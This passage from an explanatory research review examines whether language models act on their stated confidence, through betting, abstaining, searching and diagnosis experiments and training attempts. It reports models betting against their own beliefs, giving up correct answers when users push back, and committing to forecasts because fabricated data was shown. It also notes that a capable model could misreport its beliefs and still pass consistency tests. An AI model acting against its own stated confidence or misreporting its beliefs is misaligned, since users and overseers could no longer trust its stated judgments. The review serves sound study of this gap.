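If a model gives Yes a probability of 0.7 and the price is 0.4, it should bet 0.3/0.6 of its $100, or $50, on Yes. At a price of 0.8, it should bet on No, even though it gives Yes the higher probability, because a Yes ticket costs more than the 0.7 it is worth. The same formula, with a probability of 0.3 and a price of 0.2 for No, gives a stake of $12.50.

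Whichever goal and measure of confidence the researchers used, no model bet in line with its own confidence more than 79% of the time. Many of the stronger models, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side more often than not. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the Kelly stake, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

Distance from the Kelly stake is a harsh measure, because a cautious bettor has good reason to stake less. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading program that stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability estimate may be wrong. In the first example, it would bet $12.50 instead of $50. The smaller bet is still on Yes, so the side a model chooses is better evidence of inconsistency than the size of its stake.

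To check that the models understood the task, Pal and colleagues also had them bet on a fair coin, with a market probability for heads of 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time. The others sometimes got the amount wrong, but only Gemma chose the wrong side, in two of its four bets.

### What could explain the reversed bets

The coin-toss prompt includes two examples of the Kelly stake at a market probability of 0.25, and the second is wrong. The first, for a model whose own probability is 0.35, is correctly $13.30 on Yes. The second, for a model whose probability is 0.15, is $13.30 on No, but the formula gives (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4, or $40. This mistake could affect how much a model bets, but not which side it bets on. The sample prompt for the Metaculus questions includes only a correct example.

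A more serious weakness of the control is that the right bet was always on the cheaper side, since heads and tails are equally likely. A model that always bought the cheaper side would have chosen correctly every time without using its own probability. The exact Kelly stakes of GPT-4o and the Gemini models are therefore better evidence of understanding than their choice of side.

On the real questions, the market price is also evidence, and a sensible forecaster might move toward it. Suppose the model ends up with a weighted average of its own probability and the price:

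p′ = wp + (1 − w)m, so p′ − m = w(p − m)

As long as the weight w is above 0, p′ is on the same side of the price as p, so learning the price can shrink a rational bet but not reverse it. In the first example, a model that gives equal weight to its own view and the market's moves from 0.7 to 0.55, and its stake on Yes falls from $50 to $25. If w is 0, the model no longer favours either side, but the prompt still requires a bet. The model would have to choose arbitrarily, and about half of its bets would count as inconsistent.

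Random variation can reverse a bet when the model's probability is close to the price. Suppose the probability the model bets on differs from the one measured earlier by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the earlier probability was 0.05 above the price, the bet will contradict it about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% if it was 0.20 above. The reported rates combine all the questions, so they don't show how many reversals occurred when the probability was close to the price.

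Random error or complete deference to the market should put a model on the wrong side at most about half the time. Random choices of side would also vary between the two goals, but the models' choices had a correlation of about 0.9 across them. Something more systematic must explain many of the reversals.

One likely cause is that the models bet on a different estimate from the one the researchers had measured. Under the betting prompt, the model had to estimate the probability itself and could reason before betting, whereas the log-probability confidence came from an immediate one-letter answer. Joshi also notes that Pal and colleagues measured confidence in a static setting and behaviour in an interactive one. A more direct test would have the model state its probability in the same reply as its bet.

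In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented a decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. The strongest model they tested showed little of this effect.

Still, measuring confidence in a separate prompt probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what models earned in games with what they could have earned by playing the best response to their own beliefs. The models earned less, even when they had already stated those beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studied models moving through simple grid worlds, similarly concludes that some failures come from how models turn information into action, though its measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

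### Looking up facts and defending answers

For decisions about whether to look something up or give in to a user, Pal and colleagues tested only whether the model's behaviour changed with its confidence in the right direction. There is no single confidence at which a model should do either, whereas a bet has a mathematically best size.

To test how models respond to a challenge, they had each model answer a question, told it that the answer was wrong or asked it to reconsider, and recorded whether it kept its answer. They measured its confidence separately, using a version of P(True) and, for the open models, the agreement among 100 sampled answers. They then calculated a consistency score:

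1. Sort the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size.
2. Calculate the share of answers in each group that the model kept.
3. Rank the groups by confidence and again by the share kept, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

If d is the difference between a group's two ranks, and there are n groups, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The score is 1 if the share kept rises from each group to the next and −1 if it falls each time. It ignores the size of the change, so a model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones could score 1. With only ten groups, scores are also noisy. If confidence had no relation to behaviour, they would typically be about 0.33 above or below zero, and only a score above about 0.65 would be convincing evidence of a relation.

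The researchers used four sets of questions: predicting the output of computer code, short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics. These are the open models' average scores, with the lowest and highest of the four in brackets:

| Model | Using P(True) | Using sampling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (−0.89 to 0.99) | 0.59 (0.02 to 0.90) |
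| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 (0.22 to 1.00) | 0.58 (0.12 to 0.99) |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 (−0.47 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.24 to 0.93) |

Llama's lowest score was −0.89, on SimpleQA with confidence measured by P(True). By that measure, Llama defended the answers it was less sure of. With sampling confidence, it scored 0.64 on the same questions. Llama's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the negative score may mean that P(True) measured its confidence poorly, rather than that Llama acted against its confidence.

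GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent of the seven models, while the Gemini models did no better than the open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 0.55 on questions it initially answered correctly and −0.06 on those it initially answered wrongly. The second figure is weak evidence because the model got only about 57 of the code questions wrong, which leaves about six answers in each group.

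Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at choosing which answers to defend. Averaged over the four sets, it kept 61% of its correct answers and 27% of its incorrect ones, the largest difference of any model. GPT-4o mini had the smallest difference, keeping 69% of its correct answers and 61% of its incorrect ones. A challenge may prompt a model to check its answer again, and its decision would then reflect new information that its earlier confidence couldn't include.

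Pal and colleagues found similar results when models could look up facts. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, which they described as reliable, and told them to use it only if they were unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was lower, but the relation was only moderate. Mistral's verbal confidence and Llama's log-probability confidence had practically no relation to how often they searched.

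The researchers tried two ways to make the open models defend their answers more consistently. The first was to change the instructions. Asking a model to state its confidence at the end of its first reply raised the average score based on sampling confidence from 0.59 to 0.77 for Llama, from 0.58 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.82 for Mistral. When the score was based on P(True) instead, only Mistral improved, from 0.42 to 0.67, and the other two got slightly worse. Telling the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest raised the score based on sampling confidence for Llama and Gemma, but not for Mistral.

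The second was activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers averaged the activations from cases where a model had kept its answer, subtracted the average from cases where it had changed its answer, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it responded to a challenge. On GPQA, this raised Mistral's score from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56.

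These gains are promising but uncertain, because the researchers used 30% of the questions to choose the best of several layers and strengths, then reported results on the full set, including that 30%. Llama's improvement of 0.34 is also about as large as the chance variation in a single score.

### Whether better-calibrated models were more consistent

Pal and colleagues also tested how well models revise probabilities when given new information. Using 767 patient records, they compared the models' revised probabilities of diabetes with those given by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. The models often departed from the rule, and extra information could make their diagnoses worse.

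The researchers then ranked the seven models by calibration and by consistency in each experiment. A positive correlation means that better-calibrated models were more consistent:

| Behaviour | Measure of confidence | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Betting, expected money | Log-probability | −0.46 |
| Betting, expected logarithm | Log-probability | −0.25 |
| Betting, expected money | Verbal | 0.25 |
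| Betting, expected logarithm | Verbal | 0.11 |
| Searching | Log-probability | 0.46 |
| Searching | Verbal | 0.69 |
| Defending answers | P(True) | 0.16 |
| Defending answers | Sampling | 0.45 |
| Belief updating | Log-probability | 0.96 |

Pal and colleagues say, based on the betting results, that well-calibrated models tend to bet against their beliefs more often. Seven models are far too few to support this. Two unrelated rankings of seven models typically have a correlation about 0.41 above or below zero, and a correlation must be about 0.79 above or below zero to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Only the correlation for belief updating is that strong. The models also aren't independent, since two developers each made two of them.

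The calibration figures for betting are also uncertain. Most of the 366 events had no known outcome yet, so the researchers measured calibration on 127 older questions, which are too few to rank similarly calibrated models reliably.

The 0.96 correlation for belief updating is also weaker evidence than it seems, because calibration and consistency with Bayes' rule both depend on the same stated probabilities. A model that states extreme probabilities can therefore do badly on both. The correlations don't establish whether better calibration generally makes a model more consistent. But one well-calibrated model that acts against its confidence is enough to show that calibration doesn't guarantee consistency.

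### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues found such a model when they had models state their confidence and decide whether to answer in the same reply. Their test, RiskEval, uses the scoring rules described earlier, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99.

The ten models answered almost every question at every penalty, and neither their accuracy nor their stated confidence changed much. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, answering so often led to huge losses at high penalties. But the models' calibration errors there were between 0.47 and 0.85, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-calibrated model behaves.

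Several models were much better calibrated on GPQA. The table shows the four with the lowest calibration errors, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The gap, calculated from the published averages, is the average distance between confidence and threshold in the decisions that went against the threshold. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | ECE | Average confidence | Action consistency | Gap | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold rule |
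|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.066 | 0.945 | 42.0% | 0.05 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.070 | 0.826 | 16.0% | 0.17 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.089 | 0.859 | 16.0% | 0.13 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.089 | 0.675 | 0.5% | 0.29 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model acting against its confidence. Its confidence was off by about 9 percentage points on average, yet only one in 200 of its decisions was consistent with that confidence. Its confidence was typically 0.29 below the level that would have justified answering. Gemini 3 Flash also acted against its confidence more often than not, but usually by only about 0.05, so its decisions were less clearly wrong.

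On school mathematics (GSM8K), nine of the ten models had an action consistency between 71% and 99% at the same high penalties. Those nine had an average confidence of at least 0.979, so answering every question was usually the right choice. Almost always answering can therefore explain both the high consistency on GSM8K and the low consistency on GPQA.

GPT-5-nano was again the exception, with an action consistency of 2%. Its average confidence on GSM8K was 0.81, well below its accuracy, so it scored slightly better than it would have by acting on its confidence.

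The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it included an instruction to provide their best answer and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues therefore tried adding an instruction for the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference. However, the prompt still included the instruction to provide a best answer and didn't state the confidence threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

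In some experiments, models do act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low.

The remedy that worked better in RiskEval was having a program apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence. On GPQA, averaged over all penalties, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.156 to 0.264 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.252 to 0.320. Always abstaining would score 0, so the stated confidence was useful.

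At high penalties, most of the gain came from abstaining more. The best score under the threshold rule on GPQA was 0.007, hardly better than never answering. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, all ten models had negative scores under the rule at high penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. Their confidence was so inflated that the rule let too many wrong answers through.

### Fabricated evidence

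Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a mistake, which should change a model's decisions. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, instead varied the amount of professional-looking but uninformative data in the prompt, which should make no difference.

In the main experiment, twelve models played an analyst whose client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Over such a short period, the price is about as likely to fall as to rise. The model could give a forecast with a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline on the grounds that nobody can predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment.

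The price ended higher in half of the 40 cases. The models committed 6.5% of the time with no data, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different company, so the models did detect data that was obviously irrelevant.

A second experiment tested whether the data had to be true. It used 24 cryptocurrency cases with four versions of the panel:

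| What the panel contained | Share of replies with a forecast |
|---|---|
| A few basic figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure taken from other dates | 36.8% |

In the last version, only the cryptocurrency's name was correct, but the models committed about as often as they did with real data. Aggarwal sometimes describes the first version as having no panel, although it included a price, a recent change and two indicators. The increase of about 12 points is therefore the effect of lengthening a short panel.

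The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Their commitment rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with the full panel, whether the full panel was real or completely fabricated. Both OpenAI models and Gemma committed nearly every time, whatever the panel contained. Four others never committed, though one mostly gave replies that the grading program couldn't read.

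The pattern also changed with the questions, so a model's commitment rate doesn't describe a fixed tendency. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed in 45.8% of cases with the real panel in this experiment, but never with the fullest panels on another set of questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 12.5% in the first case and 86.1% in the second.

Aggarwal also asked questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. The models answered these almost perfectly and never declined one, which shows that they could read the panels.

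It is less clear whether the models acted against their confidence. In the main experiment, adding the full panel raised the commitment rate by 48 percentage points, but the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Most of the commitments were forecasts close to 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The prompt set no penalty for a wrong forecast, so a model could rationally give the client a forecast of 52%.

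The stated probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The forecasts made with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. When the models gave a probability between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. The period may partly explain this, since all 257 forecasts concerned the same 40 cases and the models usually agreed with one another. The experiment shows that the appearance of evidence can strongly affect whether a model offers a forecast while hardly affecting the forecast itself. It doesn't show a well-calibrated model acting against its confidence.

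Better evidence of a gap between judgment and action comes from the prompts that had the models first decide whether the question was predictable. With the full panel, they classified it as unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the versions with no data and with the full panel, they still made a forecast in only 4 of the 910 cases they had classified as unpredictable. The models could evidently make the right judgment and act on it, but often didn't unless prompted to.

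This instruction also reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable questions. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The first instruction may have worked when the one in RiskEval didn't because it asked for an explicit judgment before the decision, though the tasks were also very different.

Aggarwal then tried to train the behaviour into a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 540 artificial questions, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, each with a reasoned example answer. Some questions included irrelevant data panels, and others included panels that settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

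After training, the model made no forecasts in the 40 original cases at any level of evidence, and it still answered every answerable question. A separate test showed that it had learned more than just to decline questions about the future. It declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as the result of a hidden die roll, and none of the 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether a timer would ring before the hour.

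But the training worked reliably only when the reply format included space for reasoning. When the format asked only for a decision and a probability, the model often searched the web for information that couldn't exist yet, instead of declining. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell. One version, trained on 516 of the 540 questions, did even worse. It gave a forecast for all 48 of the cryptocurrency and weather questions with the fullest panels, and its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

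The training also made the model's confidence less accurate. The example answers used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so the model got no practice expressing anything in between. On answerable questions in the restrictive format, its average confidence was 84.0%, but only 57.2% of its answers were right.

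## Evidence that confidence does guide behaviour

A model can make decisions that don't match its confidence and still use that confidence in some way. GPT-4o bet against its own forecasts more often than not in Pal and colleagues' experiments, but in other experiments its confidence was the best available predictor of when it would decline to answer.

### An experiment in four phases

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested how confidence affects the choice between answering and abstaining in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because that model abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain when a prompt gives them the option.

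In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options and no way to abstain. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. A temperature of 4.1 reduced its ECE to 0.046 on a separate set of questions, where its AUROC was 0.90.

In phase 2, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers then used its confidence from phase 1, when it could not abstain, to predict which questions it would abstain on.

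GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 0.77. Around that point, raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic, or how well retrieved text matched it. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

However, confidence explained less than half of the variation in abstention. GPT-4o skipped more than half of the questions but got only 69.1% of the rest right. An AUROC of 0.90 suggests that over 90% of its answers would have been right if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident.

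In phase 3, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention, which a correlation can't show. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

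Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. At the strongest settings, steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered when steered toward low confidence, compared with 53.7% when steered toward high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision.

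The steering shows that this internal state affects whether the model abstains, but it shows less clearly that the state represents confidence in the answer. In the low-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.29 and the abstention option 0.27, so the steering direction may partly represent readiness to abstain. The 67% estimate has a related problem, because the probability of the abstention option is almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

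**Phase 4: following a stated threshold.** The prompt now told the model to privately estimate the probability that its answer was correct, give the answer if that probability was above T%, and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its phase 1 confidence was lower. The two had effects of about the same size. But it did not apply the threshold accurately. In the fitted model, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

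T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would answer until the threshold reached 80%. The change was also gradual. At that confidence, the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o abstained about 18% of the time with a threshold of 0 and 85% with a threshold of 100.

A model that followed the rule exactly would have a multiplier of 1 instead of 1.80. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma almost ignored the threshold in the original prompt, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100.

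### What verbal confidence predicts

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the log-probability confidence did, but they improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even when those predictions already used the log-probability confidence.

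Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed up on this result. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, in a new prompt, it saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it, which meant showing the answer to an imaginary user, or to say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting the decision and another for predicting correctness, then subtracted the second from the first.

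The table covers four models answering without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B) on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Confidence | AUROC for correctness | Gap, lowest to highest | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, ten labelled steps | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Verbal, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

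The median for the 0 to 100 scale excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time. For four reasoning models on four tests, verbal confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median gap of 0.16.

A gap like this can appear even when a model is perfectly calibrated and acts exactly on its confidence, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong with verbal confidence. The 20 answers in the earlier calibration example are perfectly calibrated once their confidences are corrected to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If a model commits to the ten answers at 0.8 and abstains on the rest, its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, a gap of 0.24.

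Kumaran recognised this problem and used a further analysis to address it:

1. Fit a line that predicts verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, the better guide to correctness.
2. Subtract the prediction from the verbal confidence, which leaves the part that log-probabilities can't account for.
3. Measure how well this remainder predicts commitment and correctness.

The part of the ten-step verbal ratings that log-probability confidence couldn't account for still helped predict the model's decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The part of log-probability confidence that verbal confidence couldn't account for predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

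Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit, that is not an estimate of correctness. The same results could also come from errors in the model's estimate of correctness. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of medieval coins will state high confidence in its answers about them and commit to those answers, and many will be wrong. This error would predict commitment without predicting correctness, even though the stated confidence is the model's actual estimate of how likely it is to be right.

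In several cases the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Kumaran treats this as evidence that the remainder contains no further information about correctness, but the subtraction alone can produce this result. If the two measures share something unrelated to correctness, subtracting a multiple of the log-probability confidence removes too much of the information about correctness and can reverse the remainder's relation to it.

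The internal evidence is harder to explain away. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before it saw the prompt about committing. The probes predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

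Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction linked to verbal confidence, after removing the part it shared with log-probability confidence. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time. The direction came from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

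Training a model to state calibrated confidence makes the stated number a better guide to correctness, but it could do so by changing only how the model reports its internal state. The state that determines whether the model commits to an answer would then stay the same, and the model's stated confidence would become a worse guide to its behaviour. Kumaran suggests that training should target the internal state as well as the stated confidence.

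### Whether actions reveal more than stated beliefs

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare a model's stated beliefs with its decisions without knowing which outcomes it prefers. If a stated probability includes everything the model knows that is relevant to its decision, the decision should carry no further information about the outcome.

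Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 50 of the patients and not in the other 50. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, about 15 patients in each group would have the disease. If 25 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 5 of the others do, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out.

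The stated probability in this example is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients have the disease. Recalibration can't fix the problem, because it would still give all 100 patients the same probability.

The researchers also checked that higher stated probabilities shift decisions in a consistent direction. They proved that any model passing both tests behaves indistinguishably from a roughly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds them, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

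They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used models of childhood illness built by a medical expert. In all 16 combinations, the decision carried extra information about the outcome. To judge how much, the researchers measured how far the error of a predictor based on the stated probability fell when they also gave it the decision:

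| Model | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |

The discrepancies were small for the stronger models, except on heart disease, where the reduction averaged 16.3% across models and was 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability changed. Only Llama clearly failed that check, on the fever task.

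Even these figures may exaggerate the inconsistency. The models stated probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations, and both vary between attempts. Two noisy judgments of the same patient contain more information than one, so a model that always acted on its current belief could still fail the test.

### One belief behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each case, of which three called for a probability in some form and 13 called for a decision. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the replies. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

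The researchers estimated the belief from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of replies in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other replies combined.

This type of prediction only requires decisions to rise and fall with belief, so a model could be perfectly predictable and still act at the wrong threshold. The researchers therefore also gave each decision rule in three equivalent forms. For a threshold of 20%, the prompt stated the threshold, said that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it did not.

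Weaker models acted at clearly different thresholds depending on the form. These differences largely disappeared for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers show in detail, and its thresholds were also closest to the instructed ones. This is good evidence that the most capable models can work out a threshold from costs. However, all the thresholds were between 5% and 33%, and the decisions concerned outside events, not the models' own answers.

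Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change while it reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Replies that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than those that followed different reasoning. Measuring confidence in one conversation and behaviour in another will therefore make a model look less consistent than it is.

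### Bad estimates or bad use of them

A model can make a bad decision because its probability estimate is wrong or because it fails to act on a correct one. Barkan and colleagues investigated this by offering models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. They chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them and would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and its decision in the same short reply.

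A simple threshold on the stated chance of success predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The models earned less than they could have mainly because they were overconfident, not because they failed to use their estimates. Even after repeated failures, all of them predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers fitted the threshold to each model's own decisions and let it vary with the model's profit so far. The result therefore shows that the models used some threshold, not that they used the best one for maximising profit, their stated goal. With equal gains and losses, the best threshold is a 50% chance of success. All the models were risk-averse and generally wanted a higher chance before accepting.

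This caution could make up for overconfidence. As Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained experience, it accepted far fewer contracts and its profits rose, even though its predicted chances of success fell only slightly and became no better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Under a 50% threshold, some of its profitable refusals would count as failures to act on its confidence.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of loss more strictly by using problems with a known true probability. Suppose the chance of hail is 40%, a false alarm loses 3 points and a missed storm loses 7. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points with a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points without one. With these penalties, issuing a warning is better whenever the chance of hail is above 30%.

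If a model states a 20% chance and gives no warning, it loses 1 point on average because its belief was wrong. If it states the correct 40% and still gives no warning, it loses the same point because it failed to act on its belief. In general,

total loss = belief loss + decision loss

Belief loss is the extra loss from taking the best action for the stated probability instead of the best action for the true one. Decision loss is the extra loss from the model's actual action compared with the best action for its stated probability. It can be negative. For example, a model that states 20% but issues the warning anyway has a belief loss of 1, a decision loss of −1 and a total loss of 0.

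In the main test, models saw a table of past cases with up to five yes/no features and had to estimate the probability of an outcome for a new case. In separate prompts they made decisions about it at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. These are results with five features, as fractions of the largest possible loss:

| Model and reasoning effort | Belief loss | Decision loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
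| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, none | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

Models that reasoned before answering lost mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate, the same pattern Barkan and colleagues had found. Models that answered immediately often lost more by failing to act on their beliefs. Barkan's models also answered without reasoning, but they wrote down the probability just before deciding.

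Some of the belief loss comes from ambiguity in the task. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but the models weren't told this, and those that reasoned tended to estimate it using only past cases with exactly the same features. When belief loss is measured against the estimates this method gives, GPT-5.4 Mini's loss falls from 0.029 to 0.011 with reasoning and rises from 0.014 to 0.034 without it.

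Sun and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.5's decision was the best one for its stated probability:

| How the researchers asked | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and decision in separate conversations | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| Decision after the probability, in the same conversation | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Decision from the stated probability alone, without the data | 87.7% | 100% |

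With reasoning, GPT-5.5's few inconsistencies almost disappeared once it could see its own estimate, so they probably came from differences between two estimates. Without reasoning, seeing the estimate hardly helped, so the model seems to have had trouble working out the best decision from the probability and the costs.

### Training beliefs does not necessarily improve decisions

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve beliefs, decisions or both in Qwen3-8B. The table shows the changes for a task about forecasting hail, where negative numbers are improvements:

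| What training rewarded | Belief loss | Total loss, separate conversations | Total loss, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that match them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities alone greatly improved the model's stated beliefs, but its decisions hardly improved unless it had just stated a belief. Rewarding only decisions led the model to make much better ones, but the probabilities it stated remained nearly as inaccurate as before.

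Training the model to match its decisions to its stated probabilities didn't carry over to separate conversations either. It had learned to use a number already in the text, and without that number its decisions barely changed. Rewarding probabilities and decisions in separate examples worked in both settings. Developers who want calibrated confidence to affect behaviour should therefore probably train and test the behaviour too, including in conversations where the model never states its confidence.

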